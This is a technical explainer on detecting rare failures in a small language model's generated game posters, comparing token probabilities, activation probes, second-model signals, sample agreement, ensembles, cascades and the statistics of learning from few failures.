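A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it selects one. The logarithm of the selected token's probability, ℓᵢ, is 0 if that probability was 1 and strongly negative if the token was unlikely. A system that runs its own generator can get these values with almost no extra computation. Closed models often don't return them, as *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) points out.

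Outputs have different numbers of tokens, so the developer has to summarise the list. Eliseev and Maksimova (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, used these features:

- the mean, μ = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ
- the standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum
- the share of tokens with ℓᵢ below −5, a probability of about 0.7%
- a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens

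The mean log-probability alone can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a text has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.001. Its mean log-probability is −0.173, about the same as if every token had a probability of 0.84, but its minimum is −6.9 instead of −0.17. If the doubtful token is the name of an invented crime, only the minimum shows it clearly.

Some detectors instead use entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each step. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that total entropy depends on the answer's length, so an average per token is safer.

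Eliseev and Maksimova combined their features with TF-IDF features from the prompt and answer, and trained a random forest on about 68,000 responses by Mistral 7B. The AUROC was 0.88, and the log-probability features were more important to the forest than individual words.

Three choices probably made this result look better than it would be in use. The researchers kept up to four responses per prompt, including the ones that a formula based on log-probabilities rated most and least risky, so clear cases were overrepresented. They balanced their test folds by label but don't say whether they kept responses to the same prompt in the same fold. They labeled responses by combining a judge's score with a similarity measure, which they weighted so that about 35% of the responses counted as failures.

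*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for tool calls, the structured commands that language models send to other software. Using perplexity, which is exp(−μ), to detect wrong calls gave an average AUROC of 0.80 for models with 70 billion parameters but only 0.62 for models with about 8 billion, which are still larger than DefameLM. Results varied widely between models.

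Token probabilities measure how expected the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the output meets the standard. An excellent, original insult may be improbable, and a cliché that ignores the angle may be highly probable. A missing fact has no tokens, so the probabilities don't directly record the omission. They also depend on sampling settings. If a retry uses more randomness, it will select less probable tokens even when the poster is good, and a threshold chosen for first attempts will flag too many retries.

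### The generator's activations

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations as features. The simplest is a linear probe, which is logistic regression on the activations from one layer. Llama 3.2-1B, the base of DefameLM, has 2,048 activations per token in each layer, so a linear probe would add 2,049 parameters to a model with about a billion. The generator already computes the activations, so running the probe adds negligible time.

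The tool-call study comes closest to the case of a generator that usually succeeds. Each model wrote 750 calls, and Yeats and colleagues analysed only models that got more than 80% right. For each model, they trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of 525 calls, of which at most about 105 were failures. The probes had an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers of most models, and did best in the middle and late layers. They did clearly better than perplexity, especially for the smaller models. Each test set had at most 45 failures, so the figures for individual models are rough.

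When probes trained on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing parameters, were tested on others, such as invented tool names, the AUROC stayed above 0.75 for many models. That is encouraging for developers with few failures, who are unlikely to have examples of every kind.

#### Combining the tokens

A poster has hundreds of tokens, and the developer has to reduce their activations to one score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, compared three methods:

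- A mean probe averages the activations over all the tokens.
- A moving-average probe scores each token, computes Eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5Eₜ₋₁, where sₜ is the score of token t, and takes the highest value of E.
- A suffix probe adds a question about the text to the end and uses the activations at the last token.

Suppose five consecutive tokens in a 200-token text score 1 and the rest score 0. The average score is only 0.025, which is easy to miss, while the moving average reaches 0.97. The moving average therefore suits failures such as an invented theft, which occupies a few words. A missing fact has no location in the text, so adding a suffix such as "Does this poster mention every fact?" seems more promising, though the generator must process the extra tokens.

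Anthropic trained detectors to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and the tests included attacks by people who had tried to defeat an earlier safeguard. Because false alarms harm ordinary users, the researchers compared detectors at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers of four sizes, which would add about 0.6, 2, 9 or 25% to the main model's computation. The moving-average and suffix probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers, while the mean probe performed worse than the smallest one. They estimate that a moving-average probe adds about 0.1%, but this figure is only illustrative because the real architecture is confidential.

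They also copied the last layer of the main model and retrained the copy as a classifier, leaving the original unchanged. This did about as well as the 25% classifier, with an illustrative compute overhead of 4.25%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Most of the useful information seems to be in the activations already, so a developer who can use slightly more compute than a linear probe needs could try retraining one layer before anything larger.

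These detectors read only prompts, and half of the training examples were harmful, so the result may not carry over to rare failures in generated text. Output detection has the advantage that a probe can score tokens as the generator produces them, whereas a separate classifier adds a delay after the text is finished.

Other evidence also favours probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), probes matched language-model classifiers at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a somewhat larger probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama identified toxic messages slightly better than a separate fine-tuned model (F1 of 84.5% against 82.2%).

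In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector based on activations had a higher AUROC than an outside judge for outputs of every length. The longest tenth included only 31 examples, too few to be sure of a difference.

#### Where probes break down

Probes can fail when the text differs from their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where harmful content may be only a small part. Posters vary little in length, but a detector for a document summariser would face this problem. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos disrupted probes that read a single token position. The effect was strong at the typo and faded within a few tokens, so reading a slightly later token fixed the problem.

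The developer should also be careful with probes that predict failure before generation starts. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that such a probe can detect a coming hallucination. For posters, the developer could use one to identify the hardest inputs and give them a stock text without attempting generation. But the activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every attempt, so the probe would give every retry the same score. On the input that DefameLM's 8-bit version got right 21% of the time, it would not distinguish the good posters from the bad ones.

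The software that runs the generator must make the activations available. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does this for two popular systems, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. A probe can run before each new token, in time to stop the output, or in the background, without delaying the response. A game that uses another system may need custom code.

### Activations from a second model

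Developers who use a closed generator can't see its activations, but they can give the finished text to a small open model and use that model's activations instead. In May 2026, Singh, Paudel and Roy tested this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* with seven open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The open model reads a source document, a question and an answer in one pass, without generating any text.

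The researchers computed eighteen kinds of signal. The most important concern attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes each one. If the tokens of an answer draw little on the source document, the document may not support them. The researchers measured this separately for each attention head, a component that learns its own pattern of attention. They also recorded the answer token with the least attention to the source, which should help find a single invented detail in an otherwise faithful answer.

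Singh and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 72,000 labelled examples from five public datasets. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions of data written by six language models, the best version for each open model had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 0.825, within about 0.01 of the largest model. That difference could be noise in a test set of around 2,300 examples. At 8 bits per parameter, the smallest model would take about 0.5 GB of memory, but one of the eighteen signals comes from another hallucination detector, which would need memory too.

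The results were much worse on data from other sources. On AggreFact, which the researchers had kept out of training, balanced accuracy was 67 to 70%, compared with 75% for an existing fact-checking model. They attribute this to length, because they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters, while those in AggreFact averaged about 3,000. For several signals, values typical of failures in one dataset were typical of good outputs in the other.

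Singh and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that the method works equally well for every generator. Their processed data didn't record which model wrote each answer, so they divided the test set into artificial groups and reported results for those.

DefameLM's developers have less need for a second model because they can use the generator's own activations. A second model would still have the benefit that its activations for a given text stay the same when they update the generator.

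### Agreement among repeated samples

The last signal comes from running the generator several times on the same input. If it answers "1742" once and gives four other dates on later attempts, its answer is probably unreliable. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used method, scores an answer by how inconsistent it is with the other samples. The method doesn't need token probabilities or activations, so it works with closed models, and computing the score requires no labelled failures.

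However, it is slow. If a poster takes up to five seconds, four extra samples could take another twenty seconds before any comparison begins. In the bank's tests, a version of SelfCheckGPT that used Llama 3.1 70B to compare samples processed 0.41 sentences per second, not counting the time to generate them. Its AUROC was 0.643 on the sustainability answers and 0.781 on the credit-policy answers, well below the scores of the small detectors from Poey and colleagues.

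Agreement also cannot reveal an error that the generator makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. All four types of detector in the study had trouble with them, including those that don't rely on agreement. A probe that also used activations from a different model did better, probably because the second model is less likely to make the same mistake.

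The method is also harder to apply to creative text, because good posters about the same noblewoman should differ. The developer would have to compare specific content, such as which facts each poster includes, and ignore the wording. Even then, if most posters for a hard input leave out the same fact, the one that includes it differs from the rest and gets the worst score.

### Matching the model to the number of labels

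Logistic regression is a sensible first model for almost any of these signals because it has few weights to learn when given a handful of features, such as coverage of the facts, the lowest token probability and length. Boosted trees can also learn how features interact, for example that a low token probability is worrying only in a sentence the input supports poorly, but they usually need more data to do this reliably. Fine-tuned encoders and small language models learn their own features from raw text, and the studies above trained them on thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

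Another option for a few hundred labels is TabPFN, a neural network for tables of features. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) explains that its makers trained it on a huge number of small artificial datasets, each produced by a randomly generated system of causes and effects. In effect, this training taught it which patterns are plausible in small tables. A developer gives it the labelled examples and the new case as context, and it predicts the label directly, without any change to its weights. Its makers claim that it beats earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 examples, according to *TabPFN* (2025), a review for statisticians.

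*Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (Belikova, Polev and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN as a hallucination detector. The detector's inputs came from the activations and attention patterns of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they processed the finished answers. The second version of TabPFN accepts at most 500 features, so the researchers often compressed each type of signal to 30 numbers. The training sets had 50 to 1,000 labelled answers.

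| Classifier | Average AUROC over three datasets |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression | 0.773 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.765 |
| Probe with learned weights for each token | 0.746 |

TabPFN scored highest, but it beat logistic regression by only 0.01, and each experiment had three random repeats. The number of labels made a larger difference. Averaged over the methods, AUROC on RAGTruth rose from 0.66 with 50 labels to 0.74 with 250 and 0.77 with 500. Belikova and colleagues say performance levels off after 250 labels, although on one dataset it was still rising at 1,000, from 0.59 to 0.64.

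Those numbers count all labels, but only about 15 of 250 randomly chosen posters would be failures, so a developer should not expect the same results. A probe with thousands of weights, trained with only 15 failures, can fit the training data perfectly by chance.

TabPFN and its training examples also have to be present at runtime. *Meta Models* (2026) reports 1,905 TabPFN predictions in 1.79 seconds for an unrelated task on an H200, a powerful data-centre processor. A player's computer would be slower, and the game would need memory for TabPFN. Logistic regression needs only a list of weights, so a gain of 0.01 would hardly justify the switch for the posters.

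For the poster game, the developer could start with logistic regression on length, coverage of the facts and token probabilities, then test a linear probe on the same data. If the probe catches different failures, the developer can combine the two. An encoder or adapter is worth trying once there are a few thousand labels, including a reasonable number of failures. The table compares the signals and shows how many training labels the studies used for each.

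| What the detector reads | Access needed | Added latency | Training labels | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output text alone | The finished text | Very small for word features | About 20,000 (Challa and colleagues) | Fluent text with missing or invented facts |
| Output with its input | The text and the request or documents | About 50 ms per sentence for an encoder, 100–200 ms per short text for a 3-billion-parameter model, on data-centre hardware | 74,000, mostly automatic (Poey and colleagues); 2,000 to 100,000 (Goel and colleagues) | Small changes of meaning, if the features measure only similarity; omissions, if the comparison runs only from output to input |
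| Token probabilities | A generator that returns them | Almost none | About 68,000 (Eliseev and Maksimova) | Confident errors and omissions |
| The generator's activations | Open weights and suitable software | Almost none for a linear probe | 525 (Yeats and colleagues); 70,000 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Texts unlike the training data, especially longer ones |
| A second model's activations | The text, its input and memory for another model | One pass through the second model | 50 to 1,000 (Belikova and colleagues); 72,000 (Singh and colleagues) | Documents longer than those in training |
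| Agreement among samples | Permission to run the generator repeatedly | A full generation for each extra sample, plus the comparison | None for the score, some to choose a threshold | Errors that appear in every sample |

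## Combining several detectors

A developer can combine detectors that miss different failures into an ensemble, which turns their scores into one decision. For example, the ensemble could include a detector that measures how well a poster covers the facts and a probe that scores each token.

### Flagging if any detector flags

With K detectors, each with its own score s and threshold t, the simplest rule is:

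flag if s₁ > t₁ or s₂ > t₂ or … or s_K > t_K

Combining several detectors suits a standard with several criteria, because a poster that breaks any one of them fails. The developer can train one detector per criterion, so each flag also shows which criterion the poster broke.

The drawback is that false alarms add up, as they do across a judge's seven questions. If the detectors make their false alarms independently, the combined rate is:

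f_any = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_K)

If seven detectors each flag 2% of good outputs independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.98⁷ = 13.2% of them. Among 1,000 outputs with 60 failures, that is 124 false alarms. Even if the detectors caught every failure, only about a third of the flagged outputs would be actual failures.

Independence is close to the worst case. The combined rate would be 2% if all seven detectors flagged the same good posters, and 14% if no two flagged the same one. The rate for real detectors is probably in between, since an oddly worded poster may set off several at once.

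One remedy is to leave out detectors for failures that rarely occur. GPT-4o marked no failures on three of the seven poster criteria. Using detectors for only the other four would give a combined rate of 7.8%. Another remedy is to make every threshold stricter, though this also lowers recall. To keep the combined rate at 2%, each of the seven detectors could flag only 0.29% of good outputs. The developer can set such thresholds without any examples of failures, but needs many good outputs to do so. Only about one of the 339 passing 8-bit posters in the evaluation by Munk and colleagues would score above a threshold that strict.

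Voting is a compromise in which the system flags an output if at least m of the K detectors flag it. Suppose three detectors look for the same failures, each with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, flagging an output when any detector flags it would give a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, while a two-out-of-three vote would give 90% and 0.7%. Voting would be a poor choice for detectors that cover different criteria, because an output that fails only one criterion might get only one vote.

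### Averaging the scores

Votes ignore how far each score is from its threshold. An average uses this information:

s̄ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K, and flag if s̄ > t

The weights w add up to 1 and, in the simplest version, are equal. The scores have to be on similar scales. If one detector's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's only from 0.45 to 0.55, the second will hardly affect the average. The developer can fix this by replacing each score with its rank among a few thousand recent outputs, which requires no labels.

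Another option is to average the detectors' logits, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability with the logistic function. This gives more influence to a detector whose probability is close to 0 or 1. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, the ordinary average is 0.65, but averaging the logits gives 0.87.

Whether to average or to use the "any" rule depends on whether the detectors look for the same thing. These invented scores are for two detectors with different jobs:

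| Poster | Coverage detector | Probe | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the mission | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Invents a theft | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Good but oddly worded | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The "any" rule with thresholds of 0.8 classifies all three correctly. No threshold on the average can do this, because the good poster has the highest average. Averaging can work better when two detectors give noisy estimates of the same thing. For example, if a failure scored 0.7 on both detectors and a good poster scored 0.85 on one and 0.1 on the other, the average would correctly rank the failure as more likely to be a failure, while using the highest score would reverse the order.

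### Why the detectors must make different errors

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, analysed ensembles in terms of ambiguity, their name for the disagreement among the members. Let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a good output. For any single output, the ambiguity decomposition is:

(s̄ − y)² = Σ wₖ(sₖ − y)² − Σ wₖ(sₖ − s̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is the ambiguity. The formula follows from writing each member's error as (sₖ − s̄) + (s̄ − y), squaring it and taking the weighted sum. The cross term disappears because the members' weighted deviations from their average sum to zero.

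Suppose detector A scores two failures at 0.9 and 0.3, and detector B scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. With a target score of 1 for failures, each detector has an average squared error of (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25. Averaging the two detectors' scores gives 0.6 for both failures, which has a squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the ambiguity. If B had given the same scores as A, the ambiguity would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

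Since the ambiguity is never negative, the combined detector's error by this measure is never higher than its members' average error. It beats its best member only if the ambiguity is larger than the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error. Adding a detector that guesses at random creates a lot of disagreement, but usually raises the average error by more.

The formula is exact for squared error but does not carry over directly to recall or AUROC. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) still found a similar pattern with majority votes in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They prompted six language models to find hallucinations in 800 answers from real conversations, 31.4% of which contained one. The best single model had an F1 of 63.9%. Three votes, among three or five of the models, scored 62.7%, 61.2% and 58.9%. Each vote beat the average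 F1 of its members by 2 to 4 points, but none beat the best model.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. Weak models probably contributed too, since three of the five in the worst-performing vote had an F1 of only 51 or 52%.

A developer can measure ambiguity without labels, because its formula doesn't include the label y. But this measurement can be misleading when failures are rare. At a 6% failure rate, 94% of the outputs are good, so the average disagreement mostly reflects how the detectors score good outputs. Two detectors could disagree often on good posters and still miss the same failures. Comparing their scores on the known failures separately is therefore worthwhile, even if there are only 17.

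#### Probes and text classifiers

Detectors that use different signals are more likely to make different errors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate language model fine-tuned to classify the text. The task was to detect conversations about making dangerous weapons. They averaged the two logits and tested the result on about 7,000 exchanges, with each system's threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

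Combining the probe with the text classifier missed substantially fewer harmful exchanges than using either alone. Combining two text classifiers of different sizes helped only modestly. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Nearly equal weights worked best. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but tuning a single number can't explain much of the gain.

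A larger second model does not always improve a combination more than a smaller one. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in marking the hallucinated parts of texts about images. The entry combined a fine-tuned detector of 4 billion parameters with a judge of about 400 billion parameters that was prompted but not fine-tuned, and gave the detector 80% of the weight. Performance was measured by correlation with human annotations.

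On the validation data, adding the judge raised the correlation from 0.467 to 0.470, which is well within noise. On the competition's hidden test data, it raised the correlation by about 0.03, from 0.454. Schwartz attributes the difference to noisier validation labels. Measured against those labels, the judge did no better than a system that never marks anything, so adding it didn't help. On the test data, it did clearly better than such a system. If this explanation is right, a developer with noisy labels could easily discard a useful second detector.

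The weights also mattered. On the validation data, the small detector alone had a correlation of 0.457, and averaging it equally with the judge lowered this to 0.330. Schwartz attributes the drop to the judge's coarse probabilities, which dominated the average. Equal weights are a sensible default only when the detectors are of roughly similar quality and their scores are on similar scales.

Detectors trained on one judge's labels may share its blind spots, which cause further problems in a retry loop. Training the detectors on different balanced subsamples can make their other errors differ, but it doesn't remove those blind spots.

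### Stacking

Stacking learns how to combine the scores, using a second classifier that takes the first detectors' scores as its features. With logistic regression as the second classifier, the formula is:

p(failure) = σ(b + v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + v_K s_K)

Unlike the weights in an average, the values v can be negative and need not add up to 1. The second classifier has to learn from scores on outputs that the first detectors did not train on. A detector may have memorised its own training examples, in which case its scores on them would look nearly perfect and the second classifier would trust it too much. The usual procedure is:

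1. Split the training data into five parts, called folds, keeping all outputs from one input together.
2. Train each detector on four folds and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat until every output has a held-out score from every detector.
4. Train the second classifier on these held-out scores.
5. Retrain the first detectors on all the training data.

With the 17 training failures from the 8-bit poster model, each fold would contain three or four. Each detector would train on about 13 failures in step 2, and the second classifier would use all 17 to learn one weight per detector in step 4. If the developer assigned the failures to folds at random, there would be an 11% chance that at least one fold had none. The developer can prevent this by spreading the failures as evenly as possible while keeping each input's outputs together.

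The small folds cause another problem if the developer uses them to compare settings for the second classifier. When a fold has three failures, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the fold's AUROC by about 0.33. After trying a hundred settings, the developer would probably pick one that scored well only by chance.

Simple combiners are safer because they have less to learn from the few failures available. An equal average requires fitting only a threshold. A weighted average with no negative weights is more flexible, but a few odd examples can't make it treat a high score from the coverage detector as a sign that a poster is less likely to fail, as they can with logistic regression. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces this risk for logistic regression but doesn't remove it.

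### A test of four combiners

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared several ways of learning a combination of detectors. UQ stands for uncertainty quantification, here meaning scoring how confident a model is in its answer. They tested four generators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) on nine datasets: two of maths problems, two of factual questions, one of reading comprehension, two of programming tasks and two of requests for paragraphs about rivers or mushrooms. For the paragraphs, they scored each claim separately.

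The scores came from several sources:

- token probabilities from the answer itself
- agreement with ten further samples
- the model's own assessment of whether its answer was right
- for paragraphs, how consistently other samples supported each claim

None of these scores needs training, so the researchers could skip the first stage of stacking and study only the second. They compared a weighted average, regularised logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. In each of 25 random splits, they trained on up to 70% of a dataset and tested on the rest.

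Chauhan and colleagues had 32 combinations of generator and dataset after merging the two programming datasets. The best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of them and was behind by less than 0.01 in the other two. Across the 20 settings with short answers, the median gain was about 0.03 and the largest was 0.07. They used the test results to pick both the best single score and the best of the four combiners, which no developer could do in practice. The comparison is therefore less strict than if they had picked only the single score that way.

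Performance usually levelled off after 100 to 200 labels for the weighted average, 200 to 300 for logistic regression and 300 to 500 for the tree methods. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best balance of accuracy and stability, and report gains from as few as 100 labels.

Combiners trained on one dataset were also tested on another of the same type, for example trained on one set of maths problems and tested on the other. The transferred combiner beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3. It was never more than 0.03 worse than a combiner trained on the target dataset. The generator stayed the same in all these tests, so they don't show whether a combiner trained on the 4-bit poster model's failures would work on the 8-bit model's.

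Combining scores helped least for those that needed the least compute. An ensemble of token-probability scores from a single answer beat the best single score in 11 of 20 settings, compared with 19 of 20 for an ensemble of scores that needed only text, most of which came from repeated samples. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the token-probability features are too similar. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of maths problems, all six had an AUROC of 0.74, and so did their ensemble. The poster game has no time for repeated samples, so it can't use most of the text-only scores. Adding a coverage score or a probe to token probabilities would help more than adding more token probabilities.

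#### How rare the failures were

Failures were common in most of these tests, with rates from 6 to 92% and a median of 44%. At the median rate, 100 labels include 44 failures. To collect that many, a developer would need about 730 labels if the generator fails 6% of the time, and 2,200 if it fails 2% of the time.

In seven of the 32 settings, fewer than 10% of the answers were failures. These are the closest to the rare-failure case, and the AUROC figures for them are less one-sided:

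| Generator and task | Failure rate | Best single score | Weighted average | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BigMath | 6% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BigMath | 7% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenR1-Math | 8% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
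| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HotpotQA | 6% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 9% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 7% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The weighted average and logistic regression were each worse than the best single score in one setting, the random forest in two and the boosted trees in three. That fits the argument for simple combiners, although many of the differences are small. But the training sets here contained roughly 40 to 65 failures, more than twice the 17 from the poster model, and the failure rate was at least 6% in every setting.

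### Cascades

All the methods so far run every detector on every output. A cascade runs a cheap detector first and uses a more expensive one only when the first is unsure. Kramár and colleagues define it with two thresholds, a lower one a and an upper one b:

- accept if s₁ ≤ a
- flag if s₁ ≥ b
- otherwise, use the second detector's decision

If the detectors use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per output, and the first passes a share d of the outputs to the second, the average compute per output is c₁ + d·c₂. A probe makes a good first stage because the first stage runs on every output, and a probe reduces c₁ to almost nothing. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built from two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute per output as the second and passed on around 10% of the traffic, but it still accounted for 77% of the total compute.

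The final system used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pass about 5.5% of real traffic to a text classifier, then combined their logits with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. It accepted everything else, so the probe could not flag anything alone, which helps limit false alarms. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic and used about an eighth of the computation of the cascade with two text classifiers. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single text classifier on everything, though some of that saving came from newer models and other efficiency improvements.

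A cascade can also be more accurate than either of its parts. Kramár and colleagues combined one of their cyberattack probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash, and a cascade that sent 8% of the cases to Flash did better than both. Sending many more cases to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that when the probe was confident, it was more reliable than Flash. The error bars were wide, and the researchers found the best cascade by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the advantage over Flash alone is uncertain, though the saving in cost is much clearer.

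In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested many more pairs. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The researchers then sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second classifier, and averaged the two scores.

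Averaging the probe's score with the second classifier's usually gave a higher AUROC than either alone, even with some second classifiers that were worse than the probe. When the second classifier was a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, the cascade had to run it on only 40% of cases to match running it on all of them. Adding the probe did not improve the accuracy of the strongest classifier, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but the cascade came close to it with much less compute. A prompted Gemma model with 1 billion parameters made the results much worse than the probe's alone. McKenzie and colleagues also tried taking the higher score or keeping only the second one, but averaging was the most consistent.

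Sending the middle scores to the second classifier made sense for their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, but it would be a mistake for the posters. If 6% of posters fail and the detector ranks them reasonably well, nearly all the posters around the median are good. The uncertain ones are much nearer the top of the ranking, so the thresholds should surround them instead.

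The lower threshold is the hard one to set when failures are rare. A failure that scores below it never reaches the second detector, so if 10% of failures score below it, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 90%. If the developer sets the threshold just below the lowest score among 17 failures held out from training, as many as 16% of future failures could still score below it, at 95% confidence. It is safer to set the threshold lower and run the second detector more often.

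For the poster game, a cascade would save time but not necessarily memory, because the second detector has to be available whenever the first gives an uncertain result. An adapter on DefameLM would therefore suit the game better than a separate encoder. The game could run a probe on every poster and switch to the adapter only when the probe's result is uncertain, so most players would wait no longer than they do without a detector.

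## Why a detector learns poorly from few failures

A detector can learn poorly because failures are few in number or because they are a small share of the data. Developers often blame class imbalance, the large surplus of good outputs over failures, in either case. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) defines the two conditions separately and studies datasets that meet both. A developer with 10,000 failures among a million outputs has plenty of failures to train on, even though they make up only 1% of the data. A dataset of 17 failures and 17 good outputs is balanced but gives a detector very little to learn from.

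A small share of failures is much easier to fix than a small number. The developer can usually correct for a small share in training or when setting the threshold, using the data already collected. With a small number, the developer usually needs to collect more failures or draw on knowledge from another source.

The poster data have both problems. The 8-bit version's 21 failures leave only about 17 for training and 4 for testing, while the 4-bit version's failures would leave about 63 and 16. A failure rate of 6% is not extreme, but 17 examples is very few for almost any classifier.

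*A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) varied class overlap and class imbalance separately for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The degree of imbalance had very little effect when the training set was large. Performance fell when the training set was small, which the paper attributes to too few examples of the rare class.

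### What depends on the number of failures

A detector has to estimate how failures differ from good outputs. Suppose a feature such as coverage of the facts has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The standard error of the estimated difference between their averages is

√(1/n_F + 1/n_G)

where n_F and n_G are the numbers of failures and good outputs. With 17 failures and 271 good outputs, the error is 0.25. Ten times as many good outputs would reduce it only to 0.24, while twice as many failures would reduce it to 0.18.

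Logistic regression behaves in much the same way. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001), which studies events such as wars between pairs of countries, points out that an observation contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that it is an event. This quantity is largest when p is 0.5. When events are rare, nearly all predictions are close to zero, but those for actual events tend to be higher, so each event contributes more information than each non-event.

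Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a stronger result. If events become rarer as the dataset grows, the error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not of the number of observations. Wang checked this in simulations with one feature, whose true weight was 1:

| Observations | Average number of events | Typical error in the weight |
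|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 |

The last dataset is a thousand times larger than the first, but its error is only about three times smaller, as expected with eight times as many events. In another simulation with 100,000 observations, about 400 of them events, Wang discarded non-events at random. Keeping a tenth of the non-events gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all of them, but accuracy fell when the two groups were about equal in size. King and Zeng advise that, if non-events cost money to collect, having more than two to five per event is seldom worthwhile. The 8-bit poster data already have sixteen good outputs per failure.

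#### Probabilities that are too low

Having few failures also tends to make the predicted probabilities too low. The least obvious failures are likely to be missing from a small sample, so failures look more distinct from good outputs than they really are, and the detector places the boundary too far towards them. For a model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng give the approximate bias in the constant term:

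bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

Here n is the number of observations. When π is small, the bias is close to −1/(2n_F), so it too depends mainly on the number of failures. With 17 failures, it would lower the estimate of a true 6% probability to about 5.8%, which hardly matters.

The effect is larger when the model also has to estimate the feature's weight. King and Zeng simulated this case and compared the usual probabilities with their corrected ones at many values of the feature. The largest difference averaged about 3 percentage points with 14 events in 500 observations, about 2 points with 28 events in 1,000, and 1.8 points with 30 events in 20,000. Errors of this size matter a great deal when estimating the risk of war, but much less when ranking posters.

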